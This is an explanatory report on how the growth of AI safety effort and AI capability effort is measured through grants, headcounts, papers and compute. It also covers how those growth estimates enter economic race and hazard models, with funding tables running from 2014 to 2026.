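# Measuring how fast AI safety effort and AI capability effort grow, and what the estimates do to race models

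## What is being measured, and why race models need it

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence less likely to cause harm, and AI capability research aims to make it able to do more. Since the 2010s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have written mathematical models of developers who compete to build a powerful AI system first. In many of these models, the danger depends on how much work goes into safety and how much goes into capability. Anyone who wants to put real numbers into such a model has to estimate whether safety work is growing faster or slower than capability work, and by how much.

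In a race model, two or more developers each divide limited resources between capability work, which brings a developer closer to winning, and safety work, which lowers the chance that the winning system causes a catastrophe. The modeller works out from these assumptions how the developers will behave and how likely a catastrophe is.

A modeller would ideally know how much danger a year of safety research removes, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured this. The paper models a single regulated AI company and finds that whether the regulator can promise both a cap on danger and a limit on delay depends on that number. People instead count inputs such as staff, which can be measured, and hope that they bear some steady relation to the danger removed. They may not, since a field can double its staff and learn very little.

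### Safety effort and capability effort

Safety effort is the people, money and computing power that go into making AI systems less likely to cause severe harm. The narrow count includes only work on catastrophic risks, such as humans irreversibly losing control of AI. The broad count also includes work on robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are noisy or designed to make it fail), fairness, privacy and security.

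The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus in practice on which of these counts as AI safety. They argue for the broad reading, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they complain that people in the field often talk as if only catastrophes from future systems counted. A modeller does not need to settle this. If the catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control, the narrow count is the closer match.

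Broad counts also differ from one another. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, had to write its own definition to count safety papers. The definition covers robustness, bias, explainability and alignment with human intentions, but excludes research agendas, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning and much public policy work. ETO warns that any such measurement is inherently imprecise.

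*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) began with a keyword search for words starting with "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group of papers in the resulting review dealt with noise and outliers in data, which hardly anyone making a narrow count would include. The review also leaves out most company research and all the discussion on specialist forums, where a good deal of work on catastrophic risk appears. A broad count can therefore miss some of the work that belongs in a narrow one.

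Capability effort is the people, money and computing power that go into making AI systems able to do more. Running finished models for paying customers counts as neither capability effort nor safety effort. This distinction matters most for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides a company's compute among customers, capability research and safety research, with shares that sum to one. A company can therefore increase the capability share by reducing the share that serves customers, without changing the safety share.

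### Work that fits both labels

Some work is safety effort and capability effort at once. The standard example is a team that trains a language model to follow instructions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a project of the Alignment team at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. The team started with GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing answers, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 further to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

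The result was safer in several ways. When an answer had to rely only on a supplied text, the new model made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. It also wrote about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, though its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxicity. It was also a far more useful product. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

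One way to classify the project as safety or capability effort is by its purpose. The team wanted to learn how to align AI systems with human intentions, so by this test the work is safety. But Ouyang and colleagues note that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data just to make them perform well in a particular product. The same procedure would then count as safety or capability effort depending on why a team used it, and outsiders would have to guess at the team's motives.

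Classifying work by its effect gives a different answer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored a set of chat models for general capability on a dozen ordinary tests, then checked how closely those scores tracked results on tests presented as measures of safety. For MT-Bench, which grades how well a model's replies suit human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 percent. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so MT-Bench looks like one more capability test. They propose reserving the word "safety" for research goals that the data can separate from general capability. Under that rule, a good part of instruction-following would count as capability work. But the rule sorts tests, not working hours, which limits its use for counting effort. More capable models score higher on MT-Bench, but that doesn't show how much capability a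 given month of alignment work adds.

A third approach counts the same work as both safety and capability effort. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects that most research "will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities". In its calculations, a company that gives 25 percent of its compute to safety research also gets capability progress worth another 5 percent of compute. That ratio is an assumption, but the group states it openly.

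How much it matters whether a project is classified as safety or capability work depends on what one counts. The instruction-following project produced one paper with twenty authors, and its largest fine-tuning run used less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. Reclassifying it would noticeably change a headcount of a small field but barely change a count of compute.

For growth, the size of the overlap is less of a worry than a change in its size. If ambiguous work always makes up the same fraction of each column, moving it changes the totals and leaves the growth rates alone. If it is growing faster than everything else, the labelling rule can reverse the answer. Take some invented numbers of people:

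| Kind of work | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safety | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Fits both labels | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Clearly capability | 1,000 | 1,400 | 40% |

The growth rates depend on classification, even when nobody changes jobs. If the ambiguous people count as safety, safety grows 60 percent, from 200 to 320, and capability grows 40 percent. If they count as capability, safety grows 20 percent and capability grows 45 percent.

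### Flows, stocks, shares and growth rates

Two people can also agree on every label and still report different growth, because they are measuring different kinds of quantity.

A flow is an amount per period, such as this year's spending on safety research. A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the number of chips a company owns or everything safety researchers have learned so far. In Gan's models, safety knowledge is a stock, so what researchers learn now also protects later, stronger systems. If a funder gives 10 million dollars every year, the flow doesn't grow, but the accumulated total rises from 10 million to 20 million to 30 million, which is growth of 100 percent in the second year and 50 percent in the third. If a flow grows at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at nearly the same rate. In a young field, though, the stock grows faster, so a modeller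 who mixes the two will overstate the growth of whichever side is younger. Knowledge can also go out of date as systems change, which makes the true stock smaller than the running total.

Many people work on safety only part of the time. Statisticians account for part-time work with the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working year or several part-time shares that add up to it. UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE*, a definition from the United Nations trade and development body, divides the hours spent on research and development by the hours conventionally worked in the period. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook on research statistics, distinguishes FTE from headcount. A group with three full-time safety researchers and ten students who each spend half their time on safety has a headcount of 13 and an FTE of 8.

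A share can't be interpreted without knowing what it is a share of. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan assumes a company that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety research gets 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute. A flat share can also hide rapid growth. In Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months, so a safety team with a constant 5 percent share has twice as much compute after six months.

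Whether that doubling helps is a separate assumption. In Gan's scenario, the pace of capability research depends on how much compute it gets, while the pace of safety learning depends on safety's share of the compute. If the company's total compute doubles and safety's share stays the same, capability research speeds up but safety learning does not. Anyone who thinks safety learning depends on the amount of compute would need to use a different data series in the model.

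The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. It is the number race models most often lack and the easiest to misread. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people work on safety and 1,000 on capability, and that the safety group grows by 50 percent a year and the capability group by 30 percent.

| Year | Safety | Capability | Gap | Safety's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
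| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 1 | 150 | 1,300 | 1,150 | 10% |
| 5 | 759 | 3,713 | 2,954 | 17% |
| 10 | 5,767 | 13,786 | 8,019 | 29% |
| 13 | 19,462 | 30,288 | 10,826 | 39% |
| 17 | 98,526 | 86,504 | none | 53% |

Safety grows faster every single year, and its share rises every single year, yet the gap in people keeps widening until year 13. Safety overtakes only after year 16. So "safety is catching up" and "safety is falling further behind" can both be true of the same field in the same year, the first as a statement about ratios and the second about differences. Nothing in the arithmetic settles which one matters. That depends on whether danger in the model follows the ratio of the two efforts or the distance between them. (It also depends on how long there is. No real field keeps up 50 percent a year for 17 years, and a catastrophe in year 5 would make the crossover irrelevant.)

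Growth can be reported as annual growth, logarithmic growth or doubling time, and any one of these can be converted into the others. If safety effort rises from 100 to 150 in a year, its annual growth is 50 percent. Its logarithmic growth is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Its doubling time is ln(2) divided by that figure, 0.693 / 0.405, or about 1.7 years.

The logarithmic version matters when comparing two growth rates. A quantity that doubles in a year grows by 100 percent, and one that quadruples grows by 300 percent, so comparing the percentages makes the second seem to grow three times as fast. It actually grows twice as fast, because quadrupling is doubling twice. The logarithms, 0.693 and 1.386, give the correct ratio of 2, and so do the doubling times of twelve months and six. The error is too small to notice when growth is a few percent a year,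 but it can be large in AI, where people quote doubling times in months.

### Five things to count

Researchers have tried to estimate these numbers with five measures, listed here in the order they came into use: grants, headcounts, research papers, compute, and research done by AI systems themselves. Grants measure money given over a period, but they miss what a company spends on safety from its own budget. Headcounts measure the workforce at one date. Papers cover only work that researchers finish and choose to publish, and they appear some time after the work is done. Compute is the closest match to recent race models, which already describe a company by how it divides its chips, but outsiders see little of that division. The newest measure was introduced because the older ones assume that people do the research. If AI systems take over half of a company's experiments, its research effort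 may grow while its headcount stays flat.

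## What the early models asked for, to 2020

The economists and philosophers who wrote the early models used variables rather than estimates for the amounts of safety and capability work, and worked out what follows for different values. A race model from 2013 requires a value for how careful each team is, while the growth models of 2016 and 2020 require the share of researchers who work on safety and the growth rate of research as a whole.

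### Teams that choose how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some ceiling. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

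Two more numbers describe the race. The ceiling on capability determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, a team gains only one point by dropping every precaution. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The reasoning is short when no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that trims its safety level slightly is a little more likely to win, and winning rather than losing is worth its safety level times its enmity. But its own AI becomes more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, and with two equal teams that happens half the time. The gain and the loss balance when

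safety level = capability ceiling / (enmity × number of teams)

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With a ceiling of 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they choose total safety.

In this race, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each of the two fully hostile teams learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. The chance is also 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because the stronger team then takes only as much care as its lead allows.

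Armstrong and colleagues used no data, and it is hard to see what data they could have used. Their safety level is a probability, not a number of researchers or a budget. To estimate it, a modeller would need to know how much a given budget improves safety and how much it slows development. The model has no capability effort, because capability is set by luck. It also has no time, so nothing in it can grow. Later race models use quantities that are closer to something countable. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings the AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of a threshold the race is on.

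### Researchers divided between consumption and safety

Economists came to the problem from growth theory, where effort normally means people doing research. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016, begins with a game of Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research nearly always raises consumption, but it has a small chance of killing everyone in that generation. Poor generations take the risk. As people get richer, more consumption adds less and less to their welfare while staying alive becomes worth more, and eventually they stop. (This happens only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough. If it shrinks slowly, people keep playing.)

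Jones then allows research to save lives too. Some scientists look for ideas that raise consumption and others for ideas that reduce deaths, such as drugs, seatbelts and pollution scrubbers. If a fixed fraction of scientists works on each, both kinds of knowledge grow at the same steady rate. Population growth sets that rate because it determines how fast the number of scientists can grow. But a fixed split usually isn't the best one. When the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough, the best policy is to keep moving scientists into life-saving work until almost none work on consumption. Consumption still grows, but at perhaps 1 percent a year instead of the 4 percent that was possible.

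The missing input is the share of scientists who do life-saving research. Jones looked for data on it, using health as a stand-in for life-saving research. Health's share of American research and development spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. In a group of eight rich countries, including the United States, it rose from around 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. The share of American patents for medical equipment and drugs rose from about 4 percent in 1963 to more than 13 percent in 1999. Jones warns that the match is loose, because health spending includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out fences around swimming pools.

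Jones also estimated an elasticity, the percentage by which mortality falls when health spending rises by one percent. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted American death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year while inflation-adjusted health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an elasticity of 0.29. That is probably too high, as Jones says, because it attributes the whole decline to health spending. An earlier and more careful study that he cites found 0.10 to 0.25 for people aged 20 to 80.

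In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) used the same kind of model to study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. Researchers again work either on ordinary technology or on safety. Under parameters he calls moderate, the yearly risk rises and later falls, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth makes the near future more dangerous but improves the odds of long-run survival, because society reaches the safer period sooner.

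*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a review of whether faster science is worth its dangers, points out that growth in Jones's larger model is never bad in itself and only competes with safety for researchers, whereas in Aschenbrenner's model a larger economy is more dangerous, other things equal. So a modeller needs to know how strongly danger rises with the size of the economy as well as how researchers divide their time. Aschenbrenner says that if the effect of economic size on danger is large and the returns to research diminish quickly, a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid.

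Two objections to the model matter for AI. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the model ties risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum page about the model's paper, quotes Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. In the race model, which Shulman helped write, the danger comes instead from teams that can't decide together.

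### Safety as consumption given up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model without the division of researchers. Technology grows at a fixed rate that nobody chooses. Society gains safety by giving up consumption, for instance by banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection. Hazard, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, rises with the level of technology and falls as society gives up a larger share of its potential consumption. They believe this version answers Thorstad.

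The input is now a share of consumption, and the paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that figure is probably far too low for their purpose, since it leaves out consumption lost to regulation and work that also prevents smaller disasters. They don't use it in their simulation, where society gives up nothing for safety until about 25 years from now, which they admit is unappealing.

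Among the simulation's other numbers, the growth rate of technology, the discount rate and the value people place on extra consumption come from standard macroeconomics. Today's hazard is set at about 0.1 percent a year to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and the elasticities of hazard were chosen partly to make the graph readable. With these values, humanity's chance of surviving in the long run is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

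Faster technology helps in that calculation because total risk depends on both how dangerous each level is and how long society stays there. But the result assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up together, or that policy responds well. In the paper's counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology. Humanity then has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly enough, but a catastrophe becomes certain if technology speeds up past a certain point. The hazard may still fall every year in that case, but too slowly to prevent catastrophe.

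That counterexample is much closer to the worry about AI than the main result is, because a company can double its capability research without doubling its safety research. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the paper, concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high, provided that some risky technology already exists. Even if that is right about technology as a whole, a modeller can't infer from it what happens when capability and safety grow at different speeds.

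### From hazard to the growth of knowledge

The growth models supply enough machinery to work that out. Let C stand for capability, meaning what AI systems can do, and S for the stock of safety knowledge. Suppose that hazard is

h = k × C^α / S^β

where k is a constant. The elasticity α says how strongly capability raises hazard: a 1 percent increase in C raises h by about α percent. The elasticity β says how strongly safety knowledge lowers it. This form assumes that danger depends on capability relative to safety knowledge, and not on the distance between them.

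To see how hazard changes over time, take natural logarithms:

ln h = ln k + α ln C − β ln S

The rate at which a logarithm changes is the growth rate of the thing itself, and the constant k doesn't grow. So

growth of h = α × growth of C − β × growth of S

Hazard falls when β times the growth rate of safety knowledge, S, exceeds α times the growth rate of capability, C. If α and β are both 1, safety knowledge has to grow faster than capability. If β is 2 and α is 1, it only has to grow more than half as fast as capability.

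The danger may come from developing new AI systems rather than from having them, in which case the formula should include the speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this possibility for technology in general. Including speed changes little if capability grows by the same percentage every year, because the yearly advance is then a constant fraction of the level, and making hazard depend on the advance as well only raises α.

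### From knowledge to effort, and the break-even ratio

People can count researchers and money, but not safety knowledge. Jones links research effort to knowledge with an equation that works for safety research too:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^φ

The left side is the amount of new safety knowledge per year, and R is safety effort. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and if it is 0.5, they produce about 1.4 times as much. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. A positive φ means earlier results make new ones easier to find, and a negative φ means the easy discoveries have already been made. Jones assumes that φ is below 1, which keeps the growth of knowledge from accelerating without limit when effort stays the same.

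Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of safety knowledge:

growth of S = R^λ / S^(1−φ)

Now suppose that safety effort grows at a constant rate n. In the long run, the growth of S settles at a constant rate as well. For that to happen, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same speed. The top grows at λn, and the bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth of S. Setting them equal gives

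long-run growth of S = λn / (1−φ)

This is Jones's result for life-saving ideas, with the growth of safety effort in place of population growth. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, so that each year of work adds the same amount, safety knowledge eventually grows as fast as effort. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work (λ = 0.5) and discoveries get harder (φ = −1), it eventually grows a quarter as fast as effort. If effort stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge falls toward zero, however many people are working.

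The same steps apply to capability. Write m for the growth rate of capability effort, and λ′ and φ′ for the exponents in capability research. The long-run growth of C is then λ′m / (1−φ′). Putting both results into the hazard condition, hazard falls when

βλ/(1−φ) × n > αλ′/(1−φ′) × m

The fraction in front of n measures how effective growth in safety effort is: the percentage by which hazard eventually falls for each percent that safety effort grows. The fraction in front of m measures how much hazard rises for each percent that capability effort grows. Moving the growth rates to one side gives

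[βλ/(1−φ)] / [αλ′/(1−φ′)] > m/n

The right side, m/n, is the break-even ratio, which is how many times more effective growth in safety effort must be than growth in capability effort for hazard to stop rising. Calculating it requires only two growth rates.

The ratio of the two growth rates does not depend on the sizes of the fields. A world with one safety researcher for every ten capability researchers has the same ratio as a world with one for every thousand, if each field grows at the same rate in both worlds. If safety effort stays at a constant share of all research effort, both fields grow equally fast and the ratio is 1, whatever the share is. The sizes of the fields still affect how dangerous the world is today.

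### An example with 20 and 40 percent growth

Suppose safety effort grows by 20 percent a year and capability effort by 40 percent. The derivation uses logarithmic growth rates, which are 0.182 and 0.336 here, so the break-even ratio is 0.336 / 0.182, or about 1.85. Growth in safety effort has to be about 1.85 times as effective as growth in capability effort to keep the hazard constant.

That depends on the elasticities. The table shows the long-run change in hazard for some invented values. An effectiveness of 1 means hazard changes by 1 percent for each 1 percent growth in effort.

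| Effectiveness of safety effort | Effectiveness of capability effort | Yearly change in hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +17% |
| 2 | 1 | −3% |
| 1 | 2 | +63% |
| 2 | 2 | +36% |

If safety and capability effort both have an effectiveness of 1, hazard doubles about every four and a half years. If safety effort is twice as effective, hazard slowly falls, because 2 is just above the threshold of 1.85. Each field's growth rate is the same in both rows. A φ of 0.5 in safety research and 0 in capability research, with the other elasticities at 1, would be enough to move from the first row to the second.

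A falling hazard can also leave a large total risk. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and falls forever at the rate in the second row, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point is still about 30 percent.

### A few years are not the long run

The ratio describes what happens after both kinds of knowledge have settled into steady growth. Before that, it can point the wrong way.

Take the first row of the table again, where hazard rises by 17 percent a year in the long run. Let each year of work add the same amount of knowledge on both sides. Now suppose that safety is a young field which has so far accumulated only two years' worth of work at its current pace, while capability research has accumulated five. Safety knowledge, the smaller stock, grows faster at first. If hazard starts at 100, it moves like this:

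| Year | Hazard |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 |
| 3 | 68 |
| 5 | 71 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 15 | 229 |

Hazard falls for more than three years and stays below its starting point for almost nine. Applying the break-even ratio in year 0 would therefore have given the right answer for year 15 but the wrong one for the period a government could act on that decade. The formula can also err in the other direction, because capability may for a while grow faster than it predicts if capability effort has only just started growing quickly. The models built on compute shares in 2026 cover periods as short as months, so they need the starting stocks as well as the growth rates.

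### Nobody has measured how well safety research works

The elasticities are a bigger gap. Estimating βλ/(1−φ) for AI safety requires knowing how much danger extra safety work removes, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured. Jones could make a rough estimate for health because statisticians count deaths every year, so he could compare the fall in deaths with the rise in spending. There is no yearly count of AI catastrophes to compare with the growth of safety research, and there never will be if that research succeeds in preventing them.

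The research exponents λ and φ are no easier to estimate. Jones gave consumption research and life-saving research the same exponents to make his results easier to follow, and he says there is no real evidence on whether they are alike. A modeller who copies this for AI and also sets α equal to β has assumed that safety effort and capability effort are equally effective, so the answer depends only on which grows faster. Without that assumption, better counts of researchers won't settle whether the danger is rising, because people can still disagree about effectiveness. If safety effort grows by 20 percent and capability effort by 40 percent, someone who thinks safety effort is 1.5 times as effective will conclude that the danger is rising, and someone who thinks it is twice as effective will conclude that it is falling.

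## Counting money, from the first grant totals to 2026

Charities publish their grants, so money was the first measure of safety effort that outsiders could add up. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) has the earliest series. The Centre is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

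The Centre added up the yearly spending of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superhuman AI. In 2014 there were essentially two, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and by 2016 there were more than 50.

| Year | Spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 87% |
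| 2016 | $6.56 million | 100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 60% |

(A figure of about $9 million for 2017 also circulates, sometimes credited to this review, but the review's own forecast is $10.5 million. The Centre called it a very loose guess.)

The Centre tried to count money in the year the work happened. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded research grants in 2015, and the Centre assumed the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Where an organisation worked only partly on safety, the Centre estimated the share from the organisation's list of projects. For researchers inside companies, it asked around about how much of their time went to safety and assumed a cost of $300,000 per full-time researcher, including overheads and compute.

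That last assumption affects the growth rate. Several researchers had just moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Centre notes that a lightly funded nonprofit researcher who joined OpenAI would cost about ten times as much as before. Total spending rises by the difference, even though the same person may be doing the same work.

### From budgets to grants

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours made the next estimate, $40 million for 2019, in early 2020 and published it in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). It started from the grants database of Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Because Open Philanthropy often pays for three years or more at once, 80,000 Hours averaged its AI grants over 2017 to 2019. It then guessed that smaller donors gave another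 $30 million a year to long-term causes and to the effective altruism movement itself, and assigned part of that to AI. It described the results as extremely rough.

The totals of $10.5 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019 imply growth of 95 percent a year, but they cover different spending. The 2019 figure leaves out safety researchers at companies, whom the 2017 figure includes, and every donor who did not give in the name of effective altruism. Averaging grants over three years also lowers the 2019 figure. If a foundation doubles its grants every year, its three-year average is 58 percent of what it gives in the third year.

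Public grant records for 2024 add up to about $111 million for work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $13.2 million. The US National Science Foundation gave $10 million, and OpenAI gave $9.9 million through a programme of quick grants to outside researchers. Smaller funders gave the remaining $14.5 million. Such a total requires deciding, grant by grant, what to include. A third of SFF's money, for example, went to other things.

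The two largest funders each publish a figure for 2024 that is more than two and a half times their total in the grant-by-grant count. SFF's chart shows $41 million in giving, and Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, now says it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

### Thirteen funders in 2025 and 2026

The fullest list of recent funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors fund projects that anyone can propose. The bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, gives each funder's donations for 2025 and expected donations for 2026. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the totals are sums of the rows.

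| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | A post by a member of staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from grants of over $130 million in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | "Up to" $100 million across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
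| SFF | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to 1 November, scaled up to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations to 1 November, scaled up to a year |
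| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Estimate; its predecessor closed with $3.7 million left |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

On these totals, funding grows by 227 percent in a year. Some of that growth comes from the two funders with no figure for 2025. One of them, Astralis, which mainly funds work in Asia and Europe, says it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so its true figure for 2025 may well be in the millions. For the eight funders recorded as giving money in 2025, the totals are $566 million and $1,436 million, and growth is 154 percent. That leaves out real newcomers such as the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it probably understates growth across the whole field.

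The expected amounts vary widely in reliability. SFF's is close to final, but the fund's earlier forecast was far too low. It had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round and recommended $63 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which also includes protection against biological and cyber attacks and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants.

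Manifund's *Trace*, a database of grants, includes guesses for funders that report nothing. Its compilers warn that AI did most of the sorting of grants into causes and may have made mistakes. Trace puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund at $25 million for 2026, while the bulletin gives $40 million, based on a private communication.

The rows also overlap, because funders give to one another. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and the Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if every dollar that BlueDot grants in 2026 came from Coefficient Giving, these three overlaps would come to about $16 million, less than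 1 percent of the total. Manifund also thinks overlap makes little difference overall. The Longview row could contain more overlap, since Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and some of those donors may appear in other rows.

One donor's money can appear in several rows. Moskovitz is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money and also supplied $29 million of SFF's 2026 round. Nobody has counted those dollars twice, but the field depends on fewer people than a list of thirteen funders suggests.

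### The largest funder's two sets of numbers

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total, so the growth rate depends heavily on how people count its grants. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gives the funder's own series for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The table compares that series with counts from the funder's public records, in millions of dollars.

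| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from public grant records | 63.6 | 409 | 287 so far |
| Coefficient Giving's own figures | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |

The first row can't be used to measure growth. For 2024 it includes only grants that someone judged to be about risks from advanced AI, but for 2025 it includes everything in two of the foundation's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. This change makes the foundation's giving seem to grow more than sixfold. In the same records, giving appears to fall by 30 percent in 2026, with two months of the year left, because the foundation's largest grants are missing. One of the missing grants is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

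The foundation's own figures at least describe the same kind of work each year. They grow by 109 percent in 2025 and by at least 185 percent in 2026. (Its giving to all causes rose by just over 50 percent in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so AI was taking a growing share.)

The same correction lowers the estimated growth of the whole field. The uncorrected totals rise fivefold, from $111 million in 2024 to $566 million in 2025. With Coefficient Giving's own figures for both years, they rise 136 percent, from $216 million to $508 million. Even that is too high, because the 2024 count leaves out Longview, which was already directing money to AI safety that year.

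### Promises and work

Coefficient Giving reports commitments, meaning money it has promised for future work. It has promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Counting promises exaggerates growth when promises are growing quickly, though by less than one might expect. Suppose each promise funds two years of work evenly, starting in the year it is made. Funded work then rises from about $260 million in 2025 to $676 million in 2026, or by 160 percent, compared with 185 percent for promises. If the foundation promised $1 billion again in 2027, funded work would still grow by 48 percent that year. A modeller who wants to know how much research is happening should spread grants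 over the years they fund, as the Centre for Effective Altruism did for 2015 to 2017.

Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries to compete for staff and to buy more compute for experiments. The compute may well produce better research, but paying existing staff more raises spending without adding people. A good deal of the money does not fund safety research. BlueDot, for example, is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people, and Epoch AI's new grant pays partly for studying the economics of AI. In the race models, such spending matters only if it later leads to more safety knowledge.

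These problems matter less over a longer period. The total rises from $1.75 million in 2014 to an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, an average of 79 percent a year. If the true total for 2026 is only half as large, the average is still 69 percent, but growth from 2025 to 2026 falls from 227 percent to 64 percent. The money data are therefore much more reliable for estimating growth over the last twelve years than over the last twelve months, and the recent models depend on short-term estimates because they cover short periods.

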